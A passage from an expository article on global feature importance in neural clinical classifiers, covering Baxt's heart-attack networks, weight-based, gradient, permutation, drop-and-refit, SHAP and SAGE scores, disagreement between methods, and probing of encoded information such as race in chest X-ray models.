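# Global feature importance in neural clinical classifiers: how it is computed, what it means and how far it can be trusted

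## Neural networks that diagnose, and the first attempts to see what drives them

A neural clinical classifier is a neural network that takes data about a patient and returns a diagnosis or a risk, such as the probability that the patient is having a heart attack or will die within thirty days. The network combines the data through many internal weights, and nobody can tell from those weights which inputs matter most. A global importance ranking is an attempt to show this by ordering the inputs by how much they matter to the model across a whole group of patients. Clinical papers now print such rankings routinely, but the practice goes back to the early 1990s, when an emergency physician tried to find out which inputs his own network relied on.

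### A heart attack network from 1990

William Baxt, who worked in emergency medicine at the University of California, San Diego, trained a neural network to recognise acute myocardial infarction (heart attack) in patients who came to an emergency department with pain in the front of the chest (Baxt, 1990, *Use of an Artificial Neural Network for Data Analysis in Clinical Decision-Making*). He had the records of 356 patients, 120 with an infarction and 236 without. He trained the network on a random half of each group and tested it on the other half.

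On the test half, the network correctly identified 92% of the patients with an infarction and 96% of those without. It missed about 5 of 60 infarctions and wrongly diagnosed one in about 5 of the 118 other patients. Baxt then excluded every patient whose electrocardiogram (ECG, the recording of the heart's electrical activity) showed evidence of infarction. Among the remaining patients, the network still identified 80% of the infarctions. In those cases, it must have used something other than the obvious ECG evidence.

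Baxt considered the performance substantially better than any reported for physicians or other analytical methods. But the test half included only 60 infarctions, so a 95% confidence interval for the 92% sensitivity runs from roughly 82% to 96%.

### From patient data to a probability

A feature is one input to the classifier, such as a laboratory value, a symptom or a diagnosis code. *Patient Stratification for Improving Acute Chest Pain Management*, a recent study of the clinical problem Baxt worked on, lists 24 features for its network: age, sex, six vital signs, four blood test results and the patient's history of twelve diseases and conditions. One of the blood tests measures troponin T, a protein that injured heart muscle releases. The network makes its prediction when the laboratory reports the first blood panel, typically within an hour of arrival, and uses only features available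 by then. Without such a rule, a network can learn from entries that exist only because a doctor has already made the diagnosis.

The commonest design is the multilayer perceptron, which Dybowski and Gant (2001), in *Clinical Applications of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe as a non-linear extension of logistic regression. Write the features of one patient as x₁ to x_d. Between input and output stands a layer of hidden nodes, and hidden node j forms a weighted sum of all the features:

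h_j = w₀j + w₁j x₁ + … + w_dj x_d

Each node passes its sum through an S-shaped function f, and the output node forms a second weighted sum from the results:

r = v₀ + v₁ f(h₁) + … + v_m f(h_m)

The number r is the logit. It can take any value, and the logistic function turns it into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−r)). A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.50, a logit of 2 to 0.88 and a logit of −2 to 0.12.

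The weights start at random values, and a training algorithm adjusts them step by step to reduce the disagreement between the predicted probabilities p and the recorded outcomes y (1 for disease, 0 for none). The usual measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy, the sum over patients of −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], which grows very large when a confident prediction is wrong.

Each complete fitting of this kind, called a training run, has its own random starting weights, order of presenting the data and, in many modern networks, pattern of dropout (the random switching-off of nodes during training). Two runs on the same patients may therefore produce different weights. Dybowski and Roberts (2001), in *Confidence Intervals and Prediction Intervals for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, explain that the error function can have many local minima, points where any small change to the weights increases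 the error, and that stopping the training early adds further variation. A different sample of patients would also have produced different weights.

Without its hidden layer, the network is an ordinary logistic regression with one coefficient for each feature. A clinician can read that coefficient directly as the change in the logit when the feature rises by one unit, and it is the same for every patient. With a hidden layer, a network with 20 features and 10 hidden nodes has 200 weights between the two layers, ten for each feature, and each weight's effect on the output depends on the state of the node it feeds. To learn how much a feature matters, an investigator has to experiment on the trained model or compute a summary of its behaviour.

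### From a probability to a diagnosis

The decision threshold is the predicted probability at or above which a patient is classified as positive. It determines the classifier's sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom it classifies as positive (92% for Baxt's), and its specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it classifies as negative (96% for Baxt's). Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, so the right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. For chest pain, sending home a patient who is having a heart attack is much worse than keeping a healthy person for observation, so there is a strong case for a threshold well below one half.

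How a designer arranges networks can matter as much as the data they receive. Baxt (1992), in *Improving the Accuracy of an Artificial Neural Network*, used a threshold on one network's output to decide which patients to pass to a second network, trained on high-risk patients. The pair found 39 of 40 infarctions and wrongly flagged 5 of 306 patients without one. A single network trained on the same information also found 39 of 40 but wrongly flagged 19. Because the two systems classified some patients differently, a feature ranking computed for one would not necessarily hold for the other.

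Sensitivity and specificity describe a classifier at a single threshold. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every threshold, and the area under the curve, the AUROC, summarises it in one number. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ordering. *Predicting the Risk of Complications in Coronary Artery Bypass Operations* (1994) used data available before surgery to predict death in 1,257 patients at the Lahey Clinic, and reports AUROCs of 0.760 for multilayer perceptrons and 0.705 for logistic regression. *Prediction of major adverse cardiac events in the emergency department* (2024) reports 0.97 for a neural network, with 97,333 patients at a single centre.

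The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It does not show whether one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% falls ill, or how many patients have scores close to the threshold that a hospital uses. An importance score defined as a loss of AUROC has the same limitations.

### Local attribution, global importance and the reasons for wanting a ranking

A local attribution measures how much a feature contributed to the model's output for one patient, while global importance measures how much the feature matters to the model across a whole group. Global importance can be computed by averaging the absolute values of the local attributions, or by perturbing the feature and measuring how much the model's performance drops. These methods estimate different quantities.

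Readers of a clinical paper usually see only the finished ranking. *Early predicting 30-day mortality in sepsis in MIMIC-III* (2022) describes a network that uses eleven features to predict death in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Albumin, a blood protein, ranks first at 100%, followed by prothrombin time, a measure of clotting, at 85.73%, variation in red cell size at 82.81% and lactate at 76.75%. These figures are normalised so that the top feature always gets 100%, however much or little it contributes. The investigators had also preselected the features, admitting only variables that differed significantly between the patients who died and those who lived. The two decimal places do not indicate how much the figures would change if the network were retrained.

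People want such lists for several reasons, which call for different kinds of evidence. A developer looks for errors, such as a high rank for a feature that ought to be irrelevant, so the ranking only has to be true of that one model. A researcher looking for biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease) hopes that albumin's high rank reflects its importance in sepsis, which is a claim about patients and needs support from outside the model. A hospital that wants its doctors to accept the tool hopes that a familiar-looking list will reassure them. The 2024 emergency department study names interpretability among the obstacles to routine use, but a list can reassure people without being correct. A separate question is whether changing a feature would alter the output at all, or enough to change a patient's diagnosis.

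### What Baxt found inside his network

In 1992 Baxt published an analysis in the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* of the clinical variables that drove his heart attack network's decisions. He changed the inputs in the records of 706 patients and recorded how the output changed. The network relied on the ECG, as cardiologists would expect, but it also relied on rales (crackling sounds in the lungs), syncope (fainting) and jugular venous distension (swollen neck veins, a sign of raised pressure on the right side of the heart).

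Switching rales from present to absent in a patient's record shows what this network would output for a patient whose other entries were the same, but not how rales are related to infarction. Baxt also cautioned that the impact of a single variable cannot be separated from the pattern in which it occurs.

The following year, Baxt (1993) quantified the caveat in *A neural network trained to identify the presence of myocardial infarction*. He first trained a linear and a nonlinear network with the same number of inputs on the same cases. On 350 test cases, the linear network made 21 errors and the nonlinear network made 9. He then changed one variable at a time in the 706 patient patterns and plotted how much the output changed in each. For 8 of the 20 variables, the effects fell into two separate clusters, meaning that the same change to a finding had one typical effect in some patients and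 a markedly different one in others.

Suppose that a sign raises the logit by 3 in patients with a normal ECG and by 0.2 in patients with an abnormal one, and that the two groups are equally large. The average effect is 1.6, although the sign does not have an effect of that size in any patient. Any ranking built on averages will contain such numbers wherever a feature behaves like Baxt's eight features.

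The shape of the logistic curve can produce part of such a spread. The curve flattens towards its ends, so even plain logistic regression gives unequal effects on the probability scale. An increase of 2 in the logit raises a patient's predicted probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but from 0.982 only to 0.998. Two clusters of effects on an output therefore do not prove that the network combines features in a context-dependent way. The comparison of 21 errors with 9 is better evidence, since it suggests that the nonlinear network had learned something useful that a weighted sum could not express.

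In *A Neural Network Trained to Identify the Presence of Myocardial Infarction*, Baxt (1994) examined the patterns in which the double effects occurred. The effect a variable had depended on the values of the other inputs. Some of the implied relationships differed from what was then known about the predictors of infarction. Baxt inferred that the network might owe its accuracy to associations that differ from accepted clinical teaching.

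That reading is possible, but some of these associations may instead have been peculiar to the patients in his data or to how staff recorded them. High accuracy doesn't show which reading is correct, because it is measured over the network's output as a whole. A network can be right about nearly everyone and still have learned a mistaken association that affects a handful of patients.

### Error bars on a variable's effect

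Baxt next worked with Halbert White, an economist at the same university. Their paper, *Bootstrapping Confidence Intervals for Clinical Input Variable Effects in a Network* (1995), put confidence intervals on the effects of the input variables in the heart attack network. This was unusual at the time. In 2001 Dybowski and Roberts wrote that none of the medical networks covered by two 1995 literature reviews, one of them Baxt's, provided any measure of confidence even in its predictions.

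The bootstrap simulates drawing new samples when only one sample exists. In the simplest form, an investigator draws N times at random with replacement from N patients, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then trains a network on the result and computes the quantity of interest. The investigator repeats this many times, typically 25 to 200, and estimates the standard error from the spread of the results. A variant keeps every patient's inputs unchanged and reshuffles the residuals, the gaps between observed and predicted outcomes. Dybowski and Roberts cite Baxt and White for the advantage that this variant limits the conclusions to observed input values. However, it requires the strong assumption that the residuals do not depend on the inputs.

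Each bootstrap repetition trains a new network, so the interval can also include variation from different starting weights. This makes it a fuller measure of uncertainty, but a wide interval may then mean either that the study has too few patients or that networks trained on the same patients give different results. More data is the obvious remedy only for the first problem. An interval for one variable's effect also does not measure the uncertainty in its rank, which depends on how the effects of all the other variables vary across the same repetitions.

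White and Racine, in *Statistical Inference, the Bootstrap, and Neural-Network Modeling*, proposed resampling tests of whether an input, or a group of inputs, belongs in a network, and applied them to foreign exchange rates. Dreiseitl, Ohno-Machado and Vinterbo, in *Evaluating variable selection methods for diagnosis of myocardial infarction*, compared which of 43 variables different techniques select as relevant to diagnosing heart attacks. The techniques included logistic regression and two kinds of neural network.

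Baxt's papers raised three questions that apply to every later ranking. What does an importance score measure if the same finding changes one patient's output a lot and another's hardly at all? Would the score be the same if someone trained the network again? If rales rank high, should a doctor conclude something about heart attacks, about this particular network, or about her patient?

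## How global importance is computed

Baxt changed one input at a time and recorded what happened to the output of his heart attack network. Later investigators have varied both halves of that experiment. Some alter patients' values while others train a new network without the feature, and the result they record may be the predicted risk or the number of correct diagnoses. These choices can reverse a ranking, even when the model is simple enough to write on one line:

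logit = −3 + 0.5A + 6R

Here A is a normally distributed laboratory value, expressed in standard deviations from its mean. R is a rare finding, present in 1% of patients and independent of A. For a patient with an average A, the predicted probability is 5% without the finding and 95% with it. The model has no hidden layer, so anyone can see exactly how it works, but the methods below still give different answers about which feature is more important.

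### Connection weights

The oldest approach needs no patients at all. In 1991 G. David Garson proposed calculating importance from the network's weights. For each hidden node, the investigator takes the absolute weights of the incoming features and divides each by their total, which gives every feature a share of that node. She multiplies the shares by the absolute weight between the node and the output, then adds up the results over all nodes. With i for the feature and j for the hidden node:

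G_i = Σ_j |v_j| × |w_ij| / (|w_1j| + … + |w_dj|)

Dividing each G_i by the sum of all the G_i values gives scores between 0 and 1. *Opening the black box of neural networks*, a tutorial for clinical researchers, applies the method to simulated data with seven predictors of death. Type of surgery has the highest score, followed by lactate and age.

Absolute weights cannot show whether a feature raises or lowers the risk. Julian Olden, an ecologist, kept the signs and added up the products along every path from the feature to the output:

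O_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j

Garson's and Olden's methods can give very different scores for the same network. Suppose that feature 1 has weights of 2 and −2 into two hidden nodes, feature 2 has weights of 1 and 1, both output weights are 1 and all constant terms are zero. Garson's method gives feature 1 two thirds of the importance. Olden's method gives feature 1 a score of 0, because its two paths cancel, and feature 2 a score of 2. Yet feature 1 does affect the output if the hidden nodes are logistic. With feature 2 at 1, raising feature 1 from 0 to 1 lowers the logit from 1.46 to 1.22. The changes in the two hidden nodes don't cancel, because the logistic curve is steeper in some places than in others.

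Both scores take very little computation. They measure how strongly the network's weights connect a feature to the output, but ignore the values that patients actually have. They also depend on units. If a hospital records lactate in mg/dL instead of mmol/L, an equivalent network has lactate weights about nine times smaller. The tutorial adds that networks with different weights can produce very similar predictions from the same data. Two such networks may have quite different Garson scores.

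### Root mean squared gradient

The gradient, or derivative, is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a network with a hidden layer it differs from patient to patient, so a global score needs some kind of average. Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, square the gradients first so that positive and negative ones do not cancel:

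T_i = √[ (1/n) Σ_k (∂M/∂x_i)² ]

M is the model's output, n is the number of patients, and the investigator evaluates the gradient at each patient k's data. Horel and colleagues then rescale the scores to add up to 100.

They tested the method on artificial data, setting the outcome to cos(x₁) + sin(x₂) + 2x₃ + x₄ + 0.01x₅ plus a little noise. After training on 8,500 cases, the network's score for x₃ was twice that for x₄, and its score for x₅ was negligible. On a network that predicts credit card defaults, ranking 23 features over 25,000 customers took 0.5 seconds, compared with 6 hours for LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction. Gradients are fast to compute because the software that trains a network already computes derivatives, and a single backward pass gives the derivatives for all the features at once.

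For the two-feature model, the gradient of the logit is 0.5 for A and 6 for R in every patient, so R is rated 12 times as important. The score measures sensitivity to a small change, regardless of how often that change occurs, so it is not reduced by the fact that only 1 patient in 100 has R. For a yes-or-no finding, the derivative describes a change from absent to very slightly present, which never occurs in a patient. Horel and colleagues defend using derivatives for such findings on the grounds that a network handles categories as numbers internally. Gradients can also understate the importance of a feature with a critical value. If the output is flat for most patients and jumps at one point, nearly all the gradients are close to zero, however much the jump matters.

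### Permutation importance

None of these scores involves the patients' outcomes. Permutation importance does. The investigator measures the network's performance on patients it was not trained on, shuffles one feature's values among those patients, leaves the network and all other data unchanged, and measures again. With L for the loss, any measure of error for which lower is better:

P_i = L(feature i shuffled) − L(original data)

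Chance may skew the result of a single shuffle, so researchers usually average over several. Ten shuffles of each of 24 features require 240 rounds of prediction and no retraining.

*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) reports such a ranking for a neural network that predicts the risk of a heart attack, with performance measured by recall (sensitivity). Shuffling a variable labelled "angina heart attack" reduced recall by 0.15, age by 0.105 and atrial fibrillation by 0.035. With the angina variable shuffled, the network would miss another 15 of every 100 patients who go on to have a heart attack. Recall counts only those patients, so a feature that mainly prevents false alarms could score near zero here but high if the investigators had measured specificity. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) points out that permutation indicates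 reliance on a feature but not the direction of the association, so the score for age does not show whether the network treats old age as raising or lowering the risk.

Applying the method to A and R requires true labels, so this example assumes that they match the model's decisions at a 50% threshold. The model then classifies practically everyone with R as positive and everyone else as negative, with 100% accuracy. Shuffling A does not change accuracy. Shuffling R removes the finding from nearly all the patients who have it and assigns it to an equal number who do not. Each of these groups makes up 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99% of patients, so accuracy falls by 1.98 percentage points.

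A's score of zero depends on this set-up. Suppose that each patient's outcome is random, with the probability that the model predicts, and that the investigator measures cross-entropy instead of accuracy. Shuffling A then raises cross-entropy by 0.012, and shuffling R raises it by 0.053. R still ranks first, but A now scores above zero because changes in predicted risk affect cross-entropy even when they do not cross the threshold.

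Shuffling can also create patients who could not exist when features are correlated, such as a man with a pregnancy.

### Drop-and-refit importance

Instead of scrambling a feature, the investigator can remove it and train the network again:

D_i = L(network trained without feature i) − L(network trained with all features)

Statisticians call this LOCO, for leave one covariate out. With d features it requires d + 1 training runs, which may take minutes for a small network on tabular data and weeks for a large one.

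Writers disagree about what the score describes. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) presents it as a measure of how much a model relies on a feature, whereas *Feature Importance* (2023) discusses it as a property of the population the data come from. The second reading fits the calculation better, because the refitted network can compensate for the missing feature with information from the others. The score measures whether the feature improves prediction beyond the other features, for this training procedure and this amount of data.

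Removing A from the example does not reduce accuracy. Without R, the most accurate new model classifies everyone as negative and is wrong for 1% of patients, so accuracy falls by 1 percentage point. This is about half the loss under permutation, where the old model still responds to a finding that is now in the wrong patients' records and so produces false alarms as well as missed cases.

Alon, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosis Prevalence vs. Efficacy in Machine-learning Based Diagnostic Decision Support*, applied the procedure to a clinical network. They trained a multilayer perceptron on 27,615 admissions from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, to identify which of the 50 most common primary diagnoses each patient had. They then retrained it without each of 51 features in turn. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity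 with the share of positive classifications that are correct (0 is useless and 1 is perfect). The network scored 0.280 with all features.

The largest loss, 0.040, came from removing a secondary diagnosis of coronary atherosclerosis (narrowed heart arteries). Atrial fibrillation followed at 0.031 and acute kidney failure at 0.022. These diagnoses may rank high partly because the features excluded each patient's primary diagnosis, so the absence of a common code hints that it might be the primary diagnosis the model is meant to predict. Lymphocytes and marital status came next, at 0.015 each. Alon and colleagues suggested that marital status might stand in for age or economic status, or reflect a chance pattern.

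Chance is a plausible explanation, because removing 13 of the features improved the network. Removing lactate raised the F1 score by 0.013, almost as much as removing heart rate lowered it. Removing all the demographic features together, including marital status, lowered the score by only 0.001. Marital status is therefore unlikely to have added 0.015 unless age, sex and religion were lowering the score.

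Each refit adds its own random noise to the score, and Alon and colleagues made only one refit per feature. Suppose that retraining alone moves the F1 score with a standard deviation of 0.005. If all 51 features were useless, the largest gain from removing one would still be expected to be about 0.011, and the largest loss about the same. Against noise of that size, only the top few losses in their list stand out. Error in the original network's score shifts every feature's importance by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking. Averaging ten refits per feature would cut the noise by a factor of about three but would take ten times as many training runs. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how the error in a drop-and-refit score also depends on how far the fitted models fall short of the best possible ones.

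### Mean absolute SHAP

The rankings in clinical papers most often come from SHAP. SHAP is based on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing a reward among players who earned it together. Each player receives the amount they add to the reward when they join, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join. In SHAP, the players are the features of one patient, and the reward is the model's output for that patient.

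Suppose that a network's average output is a risk of 0.10. Knowing only a patient's lactate raises it to 0.20, knowing only her blood pressure raises it to 0.15, and knowing both raises it to 0.45. If lactate comes first it adds 0.10, and if it comes second it adds 0.30, so its Shapley value is 0.20. Blood pressure adds 0.05 or 0.25, which averages 0.15. Together they account for the whole increase of 0.35. For d features the general formula is:

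φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ u(S and i) − u(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and u(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of arrival orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

A network built for 24 inputs cannot run on 23, so an "absent" feature still needs a value. SHAP takes it from background data, a set of reference patients. To compute u(S), the software keeps the patient's own values for the features in S, fills in the others from each reference patient in turn, and averages the resulting outputs. A SHAP value is therefore always relative to the reference patients. Lactate of 3 mmol/L may raise the predicted risk against a background of healthy volunteers and lower it against a background of patients with septic shock. The feature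 ranking can also change with the random sample of reference patients, and with whether the fill-in values are chosen to fit the patient's other data.

*Interpreting a Recurrent Neural Network's Predictions of ICU Mortality Risk* (Ho, Aczon and colleagues, 2019) uses a single reference value instead. The network updates its estimate of critically ill children's risk of death every hour from 398 features, each given as the change since the previous hour. An absent feature gets the value zero, meaning no change. Using a single value makes the calculation much faster, and zero suits intensive care, where staff tend to record a new measurement when something has happened.

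The other practical difficulty is the number of subsets. The chest pain network described earlier has 24 features and therefore about 16.8 million subsets. KernelSHAP, the version that Ho and colleagues adapted, evaluates a sample of subsets and estimates the Shapley values by solving a weighted least squares problem. It works for any model but is slow.

DeepExplainer, the SHAP software's component for neural networks, estimates Shapley values without evaluating subsets of features. It runs the patient and a reference patient through the network and compares the activity of every node. It then passes the difference in output backwards, layer by layer, dividing it among the nodes by fixed rules until it reaches the features. It averages the results over all the reference patients. The result is exact for a purely linear network but only approximates the Shapley value where features interact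 inside the nonlinear nodes, and the software does not report how close the approximation is.

All this yields a local attribution, one number per feature per patient. The global score is the average size of these numbers:

I_i = (1/n) Σ_k |φ_i for patient k|

On the logit scale, A's SHAP value in the two-feature model is 0.5 × A. The average distance of a standard normal variable from zero is 0.80, so A scores 0.40. R's SHAP value is 6 × (1 − 0.01) = 5.94 in a patient with the finding and 6 × (0 − 0.01) = −0.06 in a patient without it. Averaging the absolute values over the 1% of patients with the finding and the 99% without it gives R a score of 0.12. A now ranks first, by more than three to one. Half of R's score comes from patients without the finding, who each contribute a tiny amount for its absence.

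The average thus hides the fact that R outweighs every other feature in the few patients who have it. A feature that matters slightly for everyone can get the same score as one that matters enormously for one patient in a hundred. The score also omits the direction of each effect. Ho and colleagues give an example in which a predicted risk is 0.30 above the background level, with contributions of 0.25 from heart rate, −0.15 from blood pressure and 0.20 from a drug dose. Without the minus sign, the three add up to 0.60, and readers can't tell that blood pressure was reducing the risk. Differences between contexts are lost too, since each of Baxt's eight variables with two clusters of effects would get a single score.

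The order of the features can also depend on whether SHAP values refer to the logit or the probability, so a clinical paper that does not state which it uses omits relevant information. On the probability scale, the scores are about 0.020 for A and 0.018 for R, nearly a tie.

### SAGE

Mean absolute SHAP takes no account of whether the predictions are right. If a network has picked up a meaningless entry in the records and responds to it strongly, that entry gets a high score. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed a method called SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) that uses Shapley's rule to share out the model's performance instead of its output. The reward for a subset of features S becomes:

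g(S) = L(same average prediction for everyone) − L(prediction from the features in S)

Replacing u with g in the Shapley formula gives the SAGE values. They add up to the model's total improvement over a constant prediction, and a feature that makes the predictions worse can have a negative value.

The software picks a patient at random and puts the features in a random order. It first treats every feature as absent by filling in values from other patients, then reveals the patient's true values one at a time and records how much the loss falls at each step. Averaging each feature's results over many repetitions gives its score, without retraining the network. The variance of the error is inversely proportional to the number of repetitions, so the software can attach a confidence interval to every score and stop once the intervals are narrow enough. These intervals cover only the random sampling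 within the calculation, not how the scores would change if someone retrained the network.

Covert and colleagues use the same framework to compare older methods. Permutation and drop-and-refit measure the effect of removing one feature from the full set. Training a separate model on each feature measures how well that feature predicts alone. SAGE averages over these two extremes and all the feature sets in between, which helps when features duplicate or complement each other. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) notes that SAGE can also credit a feature the model does not use, if that feature is correlated with one the model does use.

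*Feature Importance* concludes that Shapley values are much more complicated than drop-and-refit, take much more computation and add little. This seems right for a researcher who wants to know whether a new blood test adds anything to the existing ones. Drop-and-refit measures exactly that, while a Shapley value mixes it with the test's contribution in combinations that no hospital would use. The objection is weaker for a developer examining one finished network, because retraining would replace the network she wants to study.

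### The two features compared

The scores for A and R follow, with the true labels again matching the model's decisions wherever a method needs outcomes.

| Method | A | R | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared gradient (logit) | 0.5 | 6 | Response of the output to a small change |
| Permutation (accuracy) | 0 | 1.98 points | This model's loss when the feature's values sit with the wrong patients |
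| Drop-and-refit (accuracy) | 0 | 1 point | What a newly trained model loses without the feature |
| Mean absolute SHAP (logit) | 0.40 | 0.12 | Average amount by which the feature moves the output |
| SAGE (cross-entropy) | −0.001 | 0.037 | The feature's share of the model's performance |

Every number in the table is correct. A ranks first on mean absolute SHAP because it slightly changes the predicted risk of almost every patient. Those changes are unrelated to the outcome in this set-up, so A's SAGE value is slightly below zero. Only R improves the predictions, but it changes them for few patients.

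An investigator therefore has to choose the question before the method. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) matches methods to questions for researchers interested in the data. To find out whether a feature is associated with the outcome once the other features are known, it recommends drop-and-refit, or versions of permutation and SAGE that fill in values consistent with the patient's other features. It says nobody yet knows which of these is preferable in practice.

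### Columns and time steps

A network may receive many numbers for what a doctor considers one variable, such as kidney disease stage or heart rate. A category with three levels is usually one-hot encoded, which means it enters as a set of columns containing zeros and ones. An hourly measurement enters once for every hour. A ranking that lists these inputs separately is hard to read and can be misleading.

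Grouping columns by variable can change which variable ranks first, as Yang and Zhao (2026) show in *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification*. They used 400 records, 24 clinical variables and a tree-based model, though the arithmetic would be the same for a network. When they ranked single columns by mean absolute SHAP, the column for a urine albumin level of zero came first, at 0.084. When they grouped the columns by variable, hypertension came first, at 0.099, ahead of albumin at 0.091. Hypertension enters as two columns, yes and no, which carry the same information, so its importance is divided between them.

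Yang and Zhao added up the signed SHAP values of a variable's columns within each patient, then took the absolute value of each sum and averaged across patients. If two columns contribute 0.3 and −0.1, the variable has moved that patient's output by 0.2. Taking absolute values first would give 0.4, and variables with many categories would tend to rank higher just because they have more columns.

The other methods also require the investigator to treat a variable's columns as a group. For permutation, she has to shuffle them together, or some patients will end up with two blood groups and others with none. For drop-and-refit, she removes them all at once.

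When the input has time steps, attributions can be combined over time in different ways. Ho and colleagues take the absolute attribution in each hour, average over the hours of the stay, and then average over patients. Under this rule, a heart rate that raises the predicted risk by 0.2 in one hour and lowers it by 0.2 in the next scores 0.2. Adding the signed values first would give zero. A clinician might want either the first figure, which measures how much the variable moved the prediction in either direction, or the second, which measures its net effect. For recurrent networks, Horel and colleagues average squared gradients over all features at a given time lag. This ranks the lags instead of the variables and shows how far back the data still influence the current prediction.

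### When methods disagree about the same network

Krishna and colleagues gave the conflict between methods its usual name, the disagreement problem, and measured it for local attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises their results: across six methods and four benchmarks, the median rank correlations were below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients often contradicted each other, according to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026). (Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline, such as all zeros, to the patient's data.)

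In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) found the same thing in psychiatric data, though only for some pairs of methods. They trained networks to distinguish 70 patients with major depression from 70 healthy people by their electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from 19 electrodes. Accuracy averaged 91%. They then ranked the electrodes by importance with five methods and compared the rankings by Kendall's tau, the share of electrode pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

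Integrated Gradients and permutation agreed closely, with a tau of 0.89. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from a late layer of the network, reached 0.93. DeepSHAP, the method behind DeepExplainer, had a tau of only 0.36 to 0.44 with the other four methods, so it ordered roughly three in ten pairs of electrodes differently from each of them.

The high agreement figures are weak evidence that either method is right, because the two formulas are so similar. Grad-CAM cannot score individual electrodes, so Šarčević and Frid supplemented it with a score that multiplies each input by its gradient. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also multiplies each input by a gradient, averaged along the straight line from zero to the input.

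The set-up may explain the low figures, because the methods used different baselines and perhaps samples from different patients. DeepSHAP compared each recording with 40 randomly chosen training samples, whereas Integrated Gradients used a flat signal or random noise as its baseline. Šarčević and Frid also computed Integrated Gradients only for samples from patients whom the network had correctly classified as depressed, a restriction they do not mention for DeepSHAP.

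*Local Additive Feature Attribution* sets out a check for such cases. The investigator first confirms that both methods explain the same output and the same features, then compares their baselines and their ways of filling in absent features. The investigator also measures each method's approximation error against a longer, more accurate calculation. The methods substantively disagree only if all of this matches. By this test, the EEG study shows that choosing a different standard method can change the list of electrodes, but not that any of the methods failed.

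Methods that estimate similar quantities can rank features almost identically. SHAP and LIME, for example, both describe how features contribute to individual outputs. *Interpretable multimodal machine learning for injury risk stratification in adolescent athletes* reports their rankings of 11 features for a multilayer perceptron, based on 50 samples, and no feature differs by more than one place. SHAP and permutation importance measure less similar quantities. For a diabetes model that combines several algorithms, *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* reports a rank correlation of −0.46 between the two, which would suggest that they tend to reverse each other's order but, with only 12 features, is compatible with chance. Two of the three p-values in the comparison also do not match the correlations reported beside them.

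In the kidney disease study, hypertension had the largest grouped SHAP score. But when Yang and Zhao retrained the model leaving out one variable at a time, removing specific gravity, a measure of how concentrated the urine is, reduced accuracy the most, by 2.4 percentage points. They could not distinguish the effect of removing any single variable, including specific gravity, from ordinary variation between subsets of the data. A variable can strongly affect a fitted model's predictions even though a new model trained without it would do about as well.

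## When a feature counts as used by the model

A network uses a feature if changing that feature alone changes the output for at least one patient. In symbols, the network M uses feature i if M(a, z) ≠ M(b, z) for two possible values a and b of feature i and some patient with other features z. Testing this doesn't require knowing which patients fell ill. Baxt tested it for rales by switching the entry in each record and running his network again.

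Training rarely brings a weight to exactly zero, so almost every input to a neural network has some tiny effect on the output and meets this definition. Readers therefore learn little from "the network uses lactate" unless they also know how much the output changes, and in how many patients.

People often confuse a model's use of a feature with one of three other properties. A feature is informative if it improves prediction of the outcome beyond the other features in the data, whether or not a particular network uses it. It is a cause of the disease if changing it in the patient, not just in her record, would change her risk. Information is encoded if someone can read it from the network's internal activations (the values of its hidden nodes), whether or not it affects the output.

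A model can use a feature that adds almost no information to its other inputs. For example, a blood count includes both haemoglobin and haematocrit (the share of blood volume that red cells take up), which rise and fall together almost perfectly. A network trained on both will usually give weight to both, so editing either one changes the prediction. Yet a new network trained without one of them predicts almost as well. Conversely, smoking history helps to predict heart attacks, but a network that never receives it cannot use it.

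A model can use a feature that does not cause the outcome. A network that assesses chest pain may depend on troponin more than on any other feature. Troponin is highly informative, but its level rises because of the heart attack, so removing it from the blood would not help the patient. Smoking is a cause of heart attacks whether or not the network takes it as an input.

### Information that a network carries but may not use

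Researchers look for encoded information by training a probe, a small model that predicts some property from a trained network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, classes a successful probe as correlational evidence. A network can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found, for example, that networks trained on language tasks encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require.

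The best-known clinical case concerns race in chest X-rays. An earlier study found that a probe could predict patients' race from the activations of disease-detection networks, and concluded that such networks probably use racial cues in their decisions. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, tested that inference on 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 patients. They trained a network to detect 14 conditions, then replaced its final layer with one trained to predict race, keeping the rest of the network frozen. The new layer reached an AUROC of 0.78 for White and Black patients and 0.80 for Asian patients.

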